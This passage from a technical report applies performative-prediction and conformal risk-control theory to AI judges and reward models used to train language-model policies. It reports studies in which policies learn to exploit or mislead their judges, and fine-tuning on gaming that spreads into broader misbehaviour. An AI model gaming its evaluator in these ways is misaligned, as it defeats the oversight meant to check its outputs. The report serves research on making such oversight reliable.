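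The sampling margin allows for an unlucky sample, and the last term, which Li and colleagues call the performativity guard, allows for the reaction. For the guard to be large enough, τ must be at least as large as the sensitivity, which here means the most that the distribution of losses can shift, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the deployed threshold. The reaction then can't add more to the loss than the guard allows for, so the true loss stays at or below α after every step.

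This condition is weaker than a limit on how much the outputs change. A policy that rephrases all its answers has a sensitivity of zero if the quality of each answer and the judge's verdicts stay the same.

Suppose the target is 0.10, the margin is 0.02, τ = 0.5, and the measured loss rises by 0.2 per unit the threshold is relaxed. A step of size x is allowed if 0.2x + 0.02 + 0.5x ≤ 0.10, so the threshold may fall from 1 to 0.886. Without the guard term 0.5x, it could fall to 0.6.

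Now suppose the policy reacts to the deployed threshold. On outputs produced under a threshold of 1, the measured loss rises by 0.2 for each unit that the threshold is lowered from 1, and this rate increases by 0.5 for each unit that the deployed threshold falls. If the developer went straight to 0.6, the rate would become 0.4 and the loss would be 0.16, well above the target. The guarded method lowers the threshold more slowly and keeps the loss within the target.

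| Round | Threshold | Step | True loss after the policy reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.886 | 0.114 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.819 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.035 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.767 | 0.017 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.760 | 0.008 | 0.077 |

A developer who accepts a final loss between 0.05 and 0.10 can stop at the fifth round. The rule is to stop when the step is at most (0.05 − 2 × 0.02)/(2τ), which is 0.01 here.

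Each round needs its own labels. With steps of at least 0.01 there could be up to 100 rounds, so for 90% confidence in all of them, the margin can have at most a 0.1% chance of failing in any one round. The simplest margin that Li and colleagues offer, based on Hoeffding's inequality, then requires about 9,500 labels per round. A normal approximation reduces this to about 2,000. For an AI judge, every round also includes training a policy against the new threshold.

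A large τ makes the method impractical. At τ = 50, the first step in the example would be only 0.0016, and the method would have to allow for up to 10,000 rounds. If no number of rounds gives a small enough margin, the method returns the safest threshold, which for a judge means rejecting everything.

### Which error rate stays under control

The method needs a loss that never rises when the threshold becomes stricter. The share of all outputs that the judge wrongly accepts meets this condition, because a stricter judge accepts a subset of what it accepted before. The error rate among accepted outputs can still rise when the threshold becomes stricter.

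Suppose that out of 1,000 outputs, 100 score above 0.9 and people reject 20 of them. Another 300 score between 0.8 and 0.9, and people reject 15 of those. At a threshold of 0.8, the judge wrongly accepts 3.5% of all outputs, and its error rate among accepted outputs is 8.75%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the first figure to 2% but raises the error rate among accepted outputs to 20%. Training can easily produce this pattern, because outputs that exploit a flaw in the judge tend to get the highest scores.

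The guarantee of Jung and colleagues covers the cases that the judge decides, so it is closer to the error rate among accepted outputs than to the share of all outputs that are wrongly accepted. A developer can convert between these two rates by measuring the share of outputs the judge accepts. If the judge wrongly accepts at most 2% of all outputs and accepts at least 40%, at most 5% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If it accepts only 4%, up to half of the accepted outputs could be wrong.

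### Tests on simulated borrowers

Li and colleagues tested their method on a public dataset of credit records. A model predicted each applicant's risk of falling seriously behind on payments. The lender automatically approved applicants whose predicted risk was below a cutoff and sent the rest to human review. The loss was the share of all applicants who were automatically approved and then fell seriously behind. In the simulation, applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3, and did so if this was enough to get automatic approval.

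The target was 0.30, with 2,000 labelled applicants per round. The calculated upper bound on the sensitivity was 1.38. The method met its target when τ was above that bound, and also at the lower values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. The failure rate passed the permitted 10% only somewhere between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, which suggests that 1.38 overstates the reaction.

A second experiment controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses, which is more relevant to a developer who worries about rare but serious failures. Controlling this average requires τ to be ten times the sensitivity. The experiment used 10,000 applicants per round because only 6.4% of borrowers in the full data fell seriously behind, so most records gave little information about where to put the cutoff.

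These tests favour the method because the researchers specified the reaction themselves and could calculate a bound on it. The tests show that the procedure works when τ is about right, but not how to find τ for an unfamiliar population.

### Coverage at the stable point

Mahrous and Di Pietro work with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. For a judge with the labels "good" and "bad", a set with one label is a verdict, and a set with both is an abstention.

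To get 90% coverage from 999 labelled outputs, the developer uses the judge to score how unusual each output's true label is, and takes the 900th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new output, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the cutoff. The 90% coverage holds if the new output comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

Coverage counts every abstention as correct, so a coverage guarantee alone doesn't ensure reliable verdicts. A judge that abstains on 80% of outputs and has 90% coverage could be wrong on half of the outputs it does decide.

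The goal is coverage on the outputs that a performatively stable judge brings about. L measures how strongly outputs react to the judge, so two judges a distance d apart lead to output distributions at most Ld apart in total variation. If a judge is within d of the stable judge, and the developer calibrates it on fresh outputs produced in response to it, the transfer theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α − Ld at the stable point. With α = 0.10, L = 0.5 and d = 0.04, coverage is at least 88%.

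The proof starts from fresh calibration, which gives coverage of at least 1 − α on the current judge's outputs. Moving to the stable judge's outputs changes the probability of any event, including the event that the set contains the true label, by at most Ld.

The theorem assumes that the cutoff itself does not affect the outputs. This assumption is reasonable if the policy trains on the judge's raw score and the developer uses the cutoff only to decide which finished outputs to release. If the policy trains on the accept-or-reject verdict, moving the cutoff changes the reward, and the situation is closer to the one Li and colleagues address.

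### Why no method works for every strong reaction

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no method with a fixed number of labels can guarantee coverage at the stable point for every possible reaction and also give verdicts at least some of the time. Their proof uses a judge that predicts a single number θ, the share of outputs that are good. It compares two environments:

- **Rising.** The true share of good outputs is always slightly higher than the prediction, by an amount e, up to a maximum of 1 − e.
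- **Falling.** The true share is always lower than the prediction by e, down to a minimum of e.

Both environments have L = 1, because raising the prediction by some amount raises the true share by at most that amount. The only stable prediction in the rising environment is 1 − e, at which nearly all outputs are good. The only one in the falling environment is e, at which nearly all are bad. The verdict "good" is therefore almost always right at the first stable point and almost always wrong at the second.

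Suppose the developer has 1,000 labels and e is 0.0005. If the developer deploys a prediction of 0.5, the share of good outputs is 50.05% in one environment and 49.95% in the other, and 1,000 labels are too few to tell which environment it is. Deploying other predictions doesn't help enough either, so the developer has to abstain or risk being wrong.

The impossibility concerns guarantees that hold for all environments with a given L, but many individual environments with a large L are harmless. For instance, suppose the share of good outputs rises from 95% to 100% as the prediction goes from 0.50 to 0.51, and is constant elsewhere. Then L is 5, but the verdict "good" is right at least 95% of the time whatever the developer deploys. For any given e, enough labels would distinguish even the rising environment from the falling one. The theorem rules out only a number of labels, chosen in advance,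 that is enough for every e.

The value 1 is also meaningful only in suitable units. In the proof, a shift of 0.1 in the share of good outputs moves the best prediction by exactly 0.1. For a policy trained with a KL penalty, L is 1/(2β) in the ideal case, a value that depends on the scale of the scores. A β above 0.5 is therefore not enough to conclude that a judge is safe. One also has to know how far refitting moves the judge when the outputs shift.

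The main algorithm takes this into account. It requires L·S/m to be below 1, a condition similar to the one in the retraining theorem, where S and m describe the smoothness and curvature of the judge's loss. The algorithm retrains the judge for several rounds, averages the later judges to reduce noise, and calibrates the average on fresh outputs.

They also claim that for a finite list of judges, plain retraining followed by calibration needs little more than L < 1 and a clear gap in loss between the best judge and the others. This seems wrong. Suppose there are three judges, numbered −1, 0 and 1, and an outcome y that is either 1 or −1. The probability that y is 1 is 25% if judge −1 is deployed, 50% if judge 0 is, and 75% if judge 1 is. Let the loss of judge θ be yθ + 0.25θ². Then L is only 0.25, and judge 0 is stable. But if retraining starts from judge 1, the average losses of judges −1,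 0 and 1 are −0.25, 0 and 0.75, so it picks judge −1. By symmetry, the next round picks judge 1 again, and retraining never reaches the stable judge. A small L alone therefore doesn't make retraining work, though another algorithm might still succeed.

### How many more labels a reaction requires

When L is below 1, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/(1 − L)². An L of 0.5 requires four times as many labels as no reaction, and an L of 0.9 requires 100 times as many.

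The reason is that the loop amplifies small errors. Suppose the share of good outputs is *a* + *L*θ when the judge predicts θ. The stable prediction is *a*/(1 − *L*), so an error of 0.01 in estimating *a* becomes an error of 0.02 at *L* = 0.5 and 0.1 at *L* = 0.9. To compensate, the developer has to estimate *a* twice as precisely in the first case and ten times as precisely in the second, and precision improves only with the square root of the number of labels. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method that gives verdicts can beat this rate in the worst case. Their main algorithm matches it, up to logarithmic factors, if *S*/*m* is close to 1.

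In simulations with L up to 0.7, the number of samples needed to bring coverage within 2 percentage points of a 90% target fit the formula 107/(1 − L)² + 97 well. The formula gives 204 samples when there is no reaction (L = 0) and 525 at L = 0.5. This is 2.6 times as many, although 1/(1 − L)² quadruples, because the 97 doesn't depend on L.

In simulations of the rising and falling environments, the algorithm failed every time with 5,000 samples or more, nearly always by returning both labels. With 500 samples it failed about 74% of the time. These figures are consistent with the proof, which doesn't imply that every attempt fails.

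The test on credit data used real applicants with simulated changes to their features. As the changes grew, a predictor calibrated on the original data fell well below its 90% target. The retrained predictor stayed close to 90%, but its prediction intervals were noticeably wider.

### How long fresh labels last

If a developer stops training, labels a sample of the policy's outputs, sets a threshold, and uses the threshold only to filter the policy's later outputs, the ordinary guarantee applies for any value of L, even if the judge is not stable. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out because it concerns outputs at a stable point, which the developer may not have reached.

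If training continues, the guarantee weakens as the policy changes. Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the policy whose outputs people labelled and the current one, and the share of outputs wrongly accepted rises by at most the same distance. In this report's first example, the judge accepted 60% of outputs and 5% of those were wrong. If the distance reaches 0.02, the wrongly accepted share could rise from 3% to 5% of all outputs, and the error rate among accepted outputs from 5% to as much as 8.3%.

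By Pinsker's inequality, the shift is at most 0.02 if the KL divergence from the labelled policy is at most 0.0008 nats. By comparison, the best-of-n experiments of Gao and colleagues reached about 10 nats. If the square root of the divergence grows steadily during training, a run that reaches 10 nats would need about 110 rounds of labelling to stay within this limit throughout. The bound is a worst case, and the error rate may change much less than the outputs do, but a developer can't tell whether it has without labels.

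Frequent recalibration also makes each guarantee weaker. For 90% confidence that 100 thresholds are all sound, each one's chance of failure has to be 0.1%, instead of the 10% allowed for a single threshold. With 30 errors among 600 accepted outputs, this raises the upper bound on the error rate from 6.3% to 8.4%.

The calibration labels must be separate from those used to train the judge. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate on them than it is on new outputs.

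Reaching a stable judge would make the labels last longer, because the calibration stays valid as long as training against that judge keeps producing the same outputs. Near a stable judge, the calibration stays approximately valid, and the transfer theorem bounds the loss.

### Why the reaction is hard to measure

Mahrous and Di Pietro advise estimating L from pilot deployments before relying on a guarantee. If L is 1 or more, they recommend weakening the feedback instead of collecting more data. In training, this could mean a larger β or a shorter run.

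For a policy, each pilot is a training run. Two pilots with different judges give one ratio of the change in the outputs to the change in the judge. L is the largest such ratio over all pairs of judges, so pilots can show that L is above 1 but not that it is below 1.

Another problem is that two runs against the same judge usually end with different policies if their random seeds differ. Because the judges are zero distance apart, no finite L can account for the difference between the policies. A developer could define the distribution map as the average over many seeds, but would still release a policy from only one of them.

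A developer can estimate the total variation distance between two policies from the probabilities they give to their outputs, but this distance also counts harmless changes in wording, which add up over a long answer.

The sensitivity that Li and colleagues use avoids this problem because it depends only on losses. A developer could train policies against two nearby thresholds, have people label outputs from both, and compare one fixed judge's error rates on the two sets of outputs. But with error rates near 5%, measuring the difference with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points takes about 15,000 labels per policy. The result covers only that pair of thresholds, and τ has to be large enough for every pair.

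### Using the policy's own probabilities

A developer can calculate how likely a policy is to write a particular output, which a bank can't do for an applicant's response. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to avoid estimating L.

The method starts with labelled outputs from a policy known to be safe. To estimate the loss of a new policy, it weights each labelled output by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the safe one. It then caps this ratio, using the labelled outputs to choose the highest cap that keeps the average loss below the target. When the new policy runs, it randomly discards some of its outputs so that the rest respect the cap.

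This addresses the problem of rare flaws. If a flaw appears in one of every 10,000 outputs of the safe policy, a limit of 20 keeps it to about one in 500, even if training would otherwise have made it far more common.

But such limits are restrictive for long answers. If a new policy makes each of 500 tokens 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times as likely. A limit of 20 would then keep the new policy close to the safe one, even where the changes are improvements. Prinster and colleagues tested the limit on active learning and the design of biological sequences, not on a chatbot trained against a judge.

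The same paper extends the calibration method to losses that can rise as the method becomes more cautious. In a test on medical question answering, the extended method controlled the false discovery rate, the share of false claims among those it kept. This corresponds to the error rate among accepted outputs, which Li and colleagues' method doesn't cover. The extension relies on the calibration being stable, meaning that replacing one labelled example doesn't change the result much.

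*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) considers a policy that developers update many times. Each policy depends on the labels collected before it, so labels pooled across updates are no longer interchangeable. Ordinary weighting ignores this dependence and becomes unreliable when the policy changes quickly. Suppose one kind of output rises from 1% to 20% of what the policy writes. Only about ten of 1,000 old labels are for outputs of this kind, but after weighting they make up a fifth of the estimate. A single mistaken label among them would change the estimated error rate by about 2 percentage points.

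Guo and colleagues use weights that account for the whole sequence of policies and vary less. They also add a margin that covers all the candidate policies at once, because choosing the policy that looks safest favours policies whose risk has been underestimated. Their method met its target in tests that included question answering. The guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, and it requires a fallback policy that the developer already knows is safe.

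### Preparing for a list of changes

A developer who can list the likely ways of gaming a judge can calibrate it against all of them without modelling how the outputs will react. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) calibrates on the worst version of each example. For a judge, the developer would take each labelled output, produce versions with padding, a more confident tone or invented citations, and score them all. A bad answer that scores 0.4 as written and 0.7 with invented citations would count as a 0.7. Coverage then holds for every change on the list at once, and also for unchanged outputs.

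This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it relies on additional assumptions. The changes must not alter the true label, so the method covers gaming but not improvement. They also must not depend on the final threshold, although the developer can get around this by listing the responses to every possible threshold. Under these assumptions, the method needs no estimate of L or repeated retraining. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that its prediction sets may be wider than necessary if the actual response is milder than the worst case. A judge calibrated this way would abstain more often.

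If the real change isn't on the list, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between that change and the closest one listed. For deterministic changes, this distance is 1 whenever the results differ at all, so Csillag and colleagues recommend including some randomness. They also suggest using a language model to simulate the responses. Earlier training runs could also supply responses, but a new run may exploit a flaw that none of the earlier ones did.

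## Where a trained policy differs from a strategic population

Researchers developed most of this theory with people in mind, such as loan applicants and spammers. Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, note that strategic classification derives each agent's response from its original features, its knowledge of the classifier and its cost of changing those features. (In their title, "policy" means a decision rule, such as a college's admission rule.) A language model in training has no exact counterpart to any of these three inputs. Its aims, its memory and its trainer's goals also differ from what the theory assumes.

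### Starting points and costs

In the usual model, agents incur a cost for changing their original features. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) estimates this cost by comparing the population before and after it responds. In the uniform example, the cost keeps everyone who starts below 0.5 from reaching a threshold of 0.7.

A policy starts from a reference model, which gives every possible answer a probability, rather than from one original answer to each prompt. The trainer chooses a KL penalty, with coefficient β, for moving away from that model. If the policy always writes one kind of answer, the penalty is β ln(1/p), where p is how often the reference model writes that kind. For an exploit, meaning a kind of bad answer that the judge overrates, the penalty is about 9.2β if the reference model writes it once in 10,000 answers.

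Suppose the judge scores the exploit at 1 and everything else at 0. The ideal policy then uses the exploit more than half the time if p is above roughly e^(−1/β), which is one in 22,000 at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out by default because it had not improved their results. At β = 0, the ideal policy uses the exploit however rarely the reference model writes it, as long as it can, and only the length of the run limits how far the policy moves.

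So the theory limits how far agents can move, whereas a policy is limited by how rare an answer is, and rarity has no fixed connection with quality. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 worked because undeserving agents had to move further than deserving ones to reach it. For a policy, a stricter standard helps only if exploits that meet it are rarer, or score lower, than good answers that meet it.

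The best reply is to treat each prompt as an agent whose starting point is the reference model's ability to answer it. Suppose a judge gives the same score to good answers and to one kind of exploit. Ideal training then leaves the ratio between them unchanged. On an easy prompt, the reference model might write 30 good answers for every exploit, so 97% of these high-scoring answers would still be good after training. On a hard prompt, it might write 100 exploits for every good answer, so only 1% would be good. A developer can estimate these ratios before training by labelling the reference model's outputs, although finding rare exploits would take many labels.

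### Aims that training produces

A loan applicant already wants the loan when the bank publishes its rule, and the rule doesn't change that. A trained policy's tendencies come partly from the judge's scores, so rewarding gaming on one task can change how the policy behaves on others.

The forum post *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* describes experiments by Taylor and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on examples of gaming in harmless tasks such as poetry and simple coding. The models then misbehaved in unrelated areas, such as by encouraging harmful actions or writing fantasies about setting up a dictatorship. According to the same post, an Anthropic study of reward hacking found that a prompt openly describing the bad training data could stop the misbehavior from spreading to other areas.

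The post argues that the model infers from its training data what kind of role it is playing. The effect of the prompt fits this explanation, because general damage to the model's weights should not depend on how the trainer describes the data, but this is only one interpretation. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which a model learns to treat satisfying the evaluator as a separate problem from doing the task, and report evidence that the resulting misbehaviour can survive later safety training.

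This undermines any method that starts from a fixed list of the agents' aims. It also means that a judge that makes few errors can still do harm, because performative risk counts only errors on the outputs the judge scores.

Performative prediction can partly accommodate this, because it makes no assumption about aims. A developer could define the distribution map to include the policy's behaviour on other tasks, and add the harm done there to the loss. The added term would not affect retraining, though, because retraining holds the outputs fixed while the developer chooses the next judge, and fixed outputs do the same harm whichever judge the developer picks. Only a search for the performatively optimal judge would account for the harm, and it would require tests on tasks that the judge never scores.

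### One set of weights

Suppose 1,000 applicants each have an independent 1% chance of discovering a trick. About ten will use it, and the number will almost never exceed 20. Suppose instead that one policy answers 1,000 prompts, and its training run has a 1% chance of finding a trick that works on all of them. Over many runs, an average of ten answers per run will use the trick, but in any single run either none will or all 1,000 will.

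Performative risk is an average, so it can be the same for a strategic population and a trained policy. But a developer who releases one policy faces a very different risk, and would see nothing wrong in 99 of every 100 pilot runs.

Sharing weights also weakens the results that rely on differences between agents. In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, the agents' combined response is smooth because each agent misjudges the classifier in its own way, but a policy's mistakes on different prompts are likely to be related. Similarly, the formula for the ideal policy treats each prompt separately, whereas updating a real network on one prompt changes its answers to others.

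Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs of a policy that had learned to mislead the gold judge, and found that it used the same strategy throughout. On a public benchmark, the strategy worked better for creative writing, where the policy ranked second among nine models that the researchers list, than for hard prompts, where it ranked sixth. Policies that started from two other base models did not do as well on the benchmark, so the result seems to depend on the starting model as well as the judge.

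A shared habit is at least easy for the developer to find once it has spread. If a flaw appears in 5% of outputs, a random sample of 100 will include at least one example more than 99% of the time. People still have to recognise the flaw, and the sample has to cover the kinds of prompt where it occurs.

### Learning the judge from samples

Agents in the basic game see the classifier and respond immediately. A policy receives scores only on the outputs it happens to write, so an exploit can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

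For example, suppose a policy initially writes an exploit once in a million outputs, and every update raises the odds of the exploit by 2%. The exploit makes up less than 1% of outputs for about the first 460 updates. It reaches 50% after about 700 and 99% after about 930. A developer who read 100 outputs after 400 updates would probably not see it. Real training is less regular, since an update can't reinforce an output that the policy has never written. With 1,000 outputs per update, a one-in-a-million output turns up about once in 1,000 updates.

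The policies that Liu and colleagues trained against reasoning judges showed a similar delay. Their gold scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates, then rose much faster. Each policy had received more than 700,000 scores before the faster rise began. The researchers think the policies had discovered effective strategies by then. The policy whose outputs they inspected had learned to mislead the gold judge. A test at 600 updates would therefore have been a poor guide to the policy at 1,100.

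This delay is a problem for any method that deploys a judge, measures the policy's reaction and then chooses the next judge. The safety margin that Li and colleagues add for this reaction is large enough only if τ covers all of it. A developer who estimates τ from short training runs could set it far too low.

Chen and colleagues show that the theory doesn't need agents with full knowledge. They assume that agents have limited ability to optimise, so each compares only a few options. For example, a college applicant can't change their age or school but can raise a test score. However complicated the admission rule is, this applicant only needs to consider the chance of admission at each possible test score. Chen and colleagues train a model to predict which option agents will choose from the values that the rule gives to those options. They treat the agents' original features as hidden differences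 between agents, so they don't need to know them.

A developer could do something similar for a policy by listing ten styles of answer and recording how their frequencies change with the scores a judge gives them. The resulting model could predict how the policy would respond to a new judge without another training run. But it would cover only the ten listed styles, and the main worry is an exploit nobody has thought to list.

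### Policies that carry earlier judges with them

As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the basic framework of performative prediction has no memory, so it doesn't fit a policy whose training continues from the previous round.

The KL formula shows how strong the memory can be. If the penalty in each round applies to movement away from the previous round's policy, the ideal policy after t rounds is

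π_t(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((s₁(y) + … + s_t(y))/β) / Z,

where s₁ to s_t are the scores from the judges used so far. The policy responds to their sum, so it never forgets a judge. Suppose the first judge overrates a flaw by one point and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the flaw by about 7.4. A second judge that is neutral about the flaw leaves those odds where they are, and removing the effect takes a later judge that penalises the flaw by a full point. This may be part of the reason why overoptimised policies recovered poorly in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues.

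*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to cases with memory. It replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next distribution as a function of the current distribution and the deployed model. In a stable pair, the model is the best fit to the distribution, and deploying the model again reproduces that distribution.

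Memory can prevent retraining from converging. In one of their examples, a judge predicts a single number θ, and the true value becomes 1 + εθ plus ε times its previous value. Without the dependence on the previous value, retraining converges for any ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.6, for example, the prediction would go from 1 to 1.6 to 1.96 and approach 2.5. With that dependence, retraining converges only if ε is below 0.5, so at ε = 0.6 the prediction goes from 1 to 2.2 to 3.64 and grows without bound.

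Brown and colleagues also analyse delayed retraining, where the developer keeps deploying the same model until the distribution settles and only then retrains. This can reduce the number of retrainings, but it doesn't help in the example at ε = 0.6. If the developer holds θ fixed, the true value settles at 2.5 + 1.5θ, so the reaction is even larger after waiting. For a policy, waiting also means training longer against one judge, which risks overoptimisation.

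Memory is harmless in some cases and helpful in others. In the one-weight example with s² = 16, plain retraining swung between weights of about 0.93 and 0.07. If only half of the outputs react to each new judge and the rest stay as they were, the weights instead go from 1 to 0.11, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35, which is close to the stable weight. This calculation ignores differences in average inflation between old and new outputs. The old outputs damp the swings, much as keeping old data in the training set does.

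The theorems of Brown and colleagues require ε to be below 1, so that differences between two distributions shrink when both react to the same model. A policy can far exceed that limit. Suppose one policy writes an exploit in 0.01% of its outputs and another in 0.1%, and both train against a judge that scores the exploit one point too high. With β = 0.2, training raises their shares to 1.5% and 13%, which widens the gap between them more than a hundredfold.

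Farina and Perdomo avoid this condition. They let the data depend on the whole history of deployed models and look for a stable sequence of models, in which no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. Like a stable mixture, such a sequence can still perform poorly.

### Performative reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) offers a different extension, in which developers deploy the policy itself. Deploying it changes both the rewards and the transition probabilities, which describe what happens after each action. In iterated RLHF, the reward changes because the developer refits the judge to the policy's latest outputs. If the developer uses only those outputs, earlier judges can affect the next one only through the current policy, so the framework doesn't need to track them separately.

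Here a policy is stable if it is the best one for the environment it produces, and optimal if it earns the most once the environment has reacted to it. Mandal and colleagues show the difference with two options, a and b. If a policy chooses a with probability p, the reward is 0.5 − εp for a and 0.5 + εp for b. Always choosing b is stable, because both options then earn 0.5. With ε = 0.2, choosing a a quarter of the time earns more, 0.525 on average, because choosing a raises the reward for b.

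"Performative Reinforcement Learning" proves that repeated retraining converges if the environment's reactions are limited and the objective includes a large enough penalty on concentrated behaviour. The required penalty can be far larger than the reward. Suppose an environment has ten states, rewards are at most 1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Even if the reward moves by only 0.01 per unit of change in behaviour and the transitions don't react at all, the guarantee requires a penalty weight above about 76,000. The total reward is at most 10, so the penalty would largely determine the policy.

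Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks what holds without limits on the reaction. As in the work of Farina and Perdomo, the learner deploys a mixture and draws one policy from it at a time. Mandal distinguishes two kinds of stability:

- A mixture is globally stable if no alternative policy would earn more on average in the environments that the mixture's policies bring about.
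- It is locally stable if no alternative set of choices looks better when each choice counts according to how often the deployed policies reach the situation where it arises.

Suppose a chatbot always answers at once and scores 0.5. If it asked a clarifying question first, it would currently ignore the reply and score 0.4. Getting better at using replies wouldn't change its score either, because it never asks. The chatbot is therefore locally stable, but not globally stable, because it would score 0.9 if it both asked and used the reply well.

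Mandal proves that a simple online algorithm reaches local stability for any reaction, even a discontinuous one. Global stability is harder to reach. In one of his examples, every mixture falls short of it by at least a fixed amount, whereas in performative prediction mixtures remove the need for any limit on the reaction. The obstacle is that the transitions change, and Mandal guarantees global stability only up to an error that grows with how much the transitions can vary.

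When a policy is trained on single answers, the next state is always the text so far plus the new token, whatever judge the developer uses. Only the reward changes in response to the policy, so there is no error from changing transitions. In conversations, the transitions may change too, as users get used to the policy and reply differently.

The algorithm, called Hedge, raises the probability of each choice according to its estimated value. When the choices are whole answers, this is the same as ideal training with a KL penalty towards the previous policy. By the standard analysis of Hedge, with scores between 0 and 1, no fixed policy within K nats of the starting point could have scored more than √(K/(2T)) higher per round, on average over T rounds. For K = 10, this bound falls to 0.1 after 500 rounds, with β at about 2.5 and the judge refitted in every round. But stability here means only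 that the policies get nearly the highest available scores from the judges that result from them, and those judges may still be wrong.

### An accurate judge and a good policy

Both theories usually measure success by the accuracy of the predictions, but a trainer wants good outputs, which an accurate judge doesn't guarantee.

Suppose people value a correct answer at 1, a wrong answer at 0 and "I do not know" at 0.2. A judge predicts 0.2 for "I do not know" and 0 for everything else. A policy that best responds to this judge always says "I do not know", so the judge's predictions are always right. Its performative risk is zero, which makes it performatively optimal. It is also stable, because there are no errors for retraining to correct. But if the reference model gave correct answers 60% of the time, training has reduced the average value of its answers from 0.6 to 0.2.

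A predictor in this setting can lower its error by finding patterns in the data or by changing the data. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the first learning and the second steering. The judge in the example steers the policy towards answers that are easy to evaluate.

Sometimes the designer wants a prediction to change the outcome and doesn't mind the resulting error. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss schools that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them. If a student's predicted chance of graduating is 40% and the help raises it to 80%, the prediction was wrong because the programme worked.

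Setting the loss to the negative of the output's quality expresses the trainer's goal within the theory. The performatively optimal judge is then the one that trains the best policy. However, every judge counts as stable, because retraining compares judges on fixed outputs, whose quality is the same whichever judge scores them. Methods that search for an optimal judge still make sense under this goal, but theorems about convergence to a stable judge are no longer useful.

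### What makes a judge a good teacher

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, a property that a judge needs besides accuracy. They define accuracy as the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Reward variance measures how widely the model's scores differ across the outputs that the current policy is likely to write.

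A small example shows why variance matters. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write three answers, with qualities 0, 0.5 and 1. One judge scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, ranking them perfectly. With β = 0.1, training against this judge raises the average quality only from 0.50 to 0.53. Another judge scores them 0.5, 0 and 1, so it ranks one of the three pairs wrongly. Training against it raises the average quality to 0.99.

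Razin and colleagues also prove that the time training needs to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, even if the ranking is perfect. They also prove that, for any starting policy, training is arbitrarily slow with some perfectly accurate reward model and much faster with some almost completely inaccurate one, because the inaccurate one gives a much higher score to a single good output. This second proof assumes that every output has its own adjustable parameter, which is a large simplification of a language model.

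In their main experiment, they trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's outputs and outputs from an existing dataset. A sixth ranked outputs the same way as the true reward but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all the reward models' scores on a common scale before measuring variance.

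| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's outputs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

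The perfectly accurate model with squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained models and sometimes fell. Models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's own outputs trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

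After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the researchers built one of them to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Including it makes accuracy look less useful than it would among ordinary reward models. Some training methods also divide each score by the standard deviation of its group, which cancels much of the effect of scores being close together.

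In a second experiment with several policies and four public reward models, the reward model that produced the most improvement also depended on the policy. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

Liu and colleagues also tested how the length of a judge's reasoning affects the policies trained with it. They trained three judges with 8 billion parameters to reason briefly, moderately or at length before scoring, and their agreement with the gold judge was about 80, 86 and 89 respectively. Policies trained with the judge that reasoned least reached high scores from it fastest and overoptimised most. Policies trained with the judge that reasoned at length got the highest gold scores, but partly by misleading the gold judge. Training with a judge that conveys a stronger evaluator's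 preferences well can therefore also teach a policy to exploit that evaluator's weaknesses.

### Low error with high regret

Regret here means how much worse the trained policy is than the best policy available under the same KL penalty, both judged by true quality. The trained policy has the highest penalised score that the judge gives to any policy, so its regret is at most

(judge's average error on the best policy's outputs) + (judge's average error on the trained policy's outputs).

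Performative risk concerns only the second term. The judge that rewards "I do not know" makes no errors on the trained policy's outputs, but it scores every correct answer at 0 instead of 1. Accuracy can therefore still work as a goal if the developer requires it on good answers that the policy doesn't yet write. The developer could have people supply such answers and check that the judge scores them correctly.

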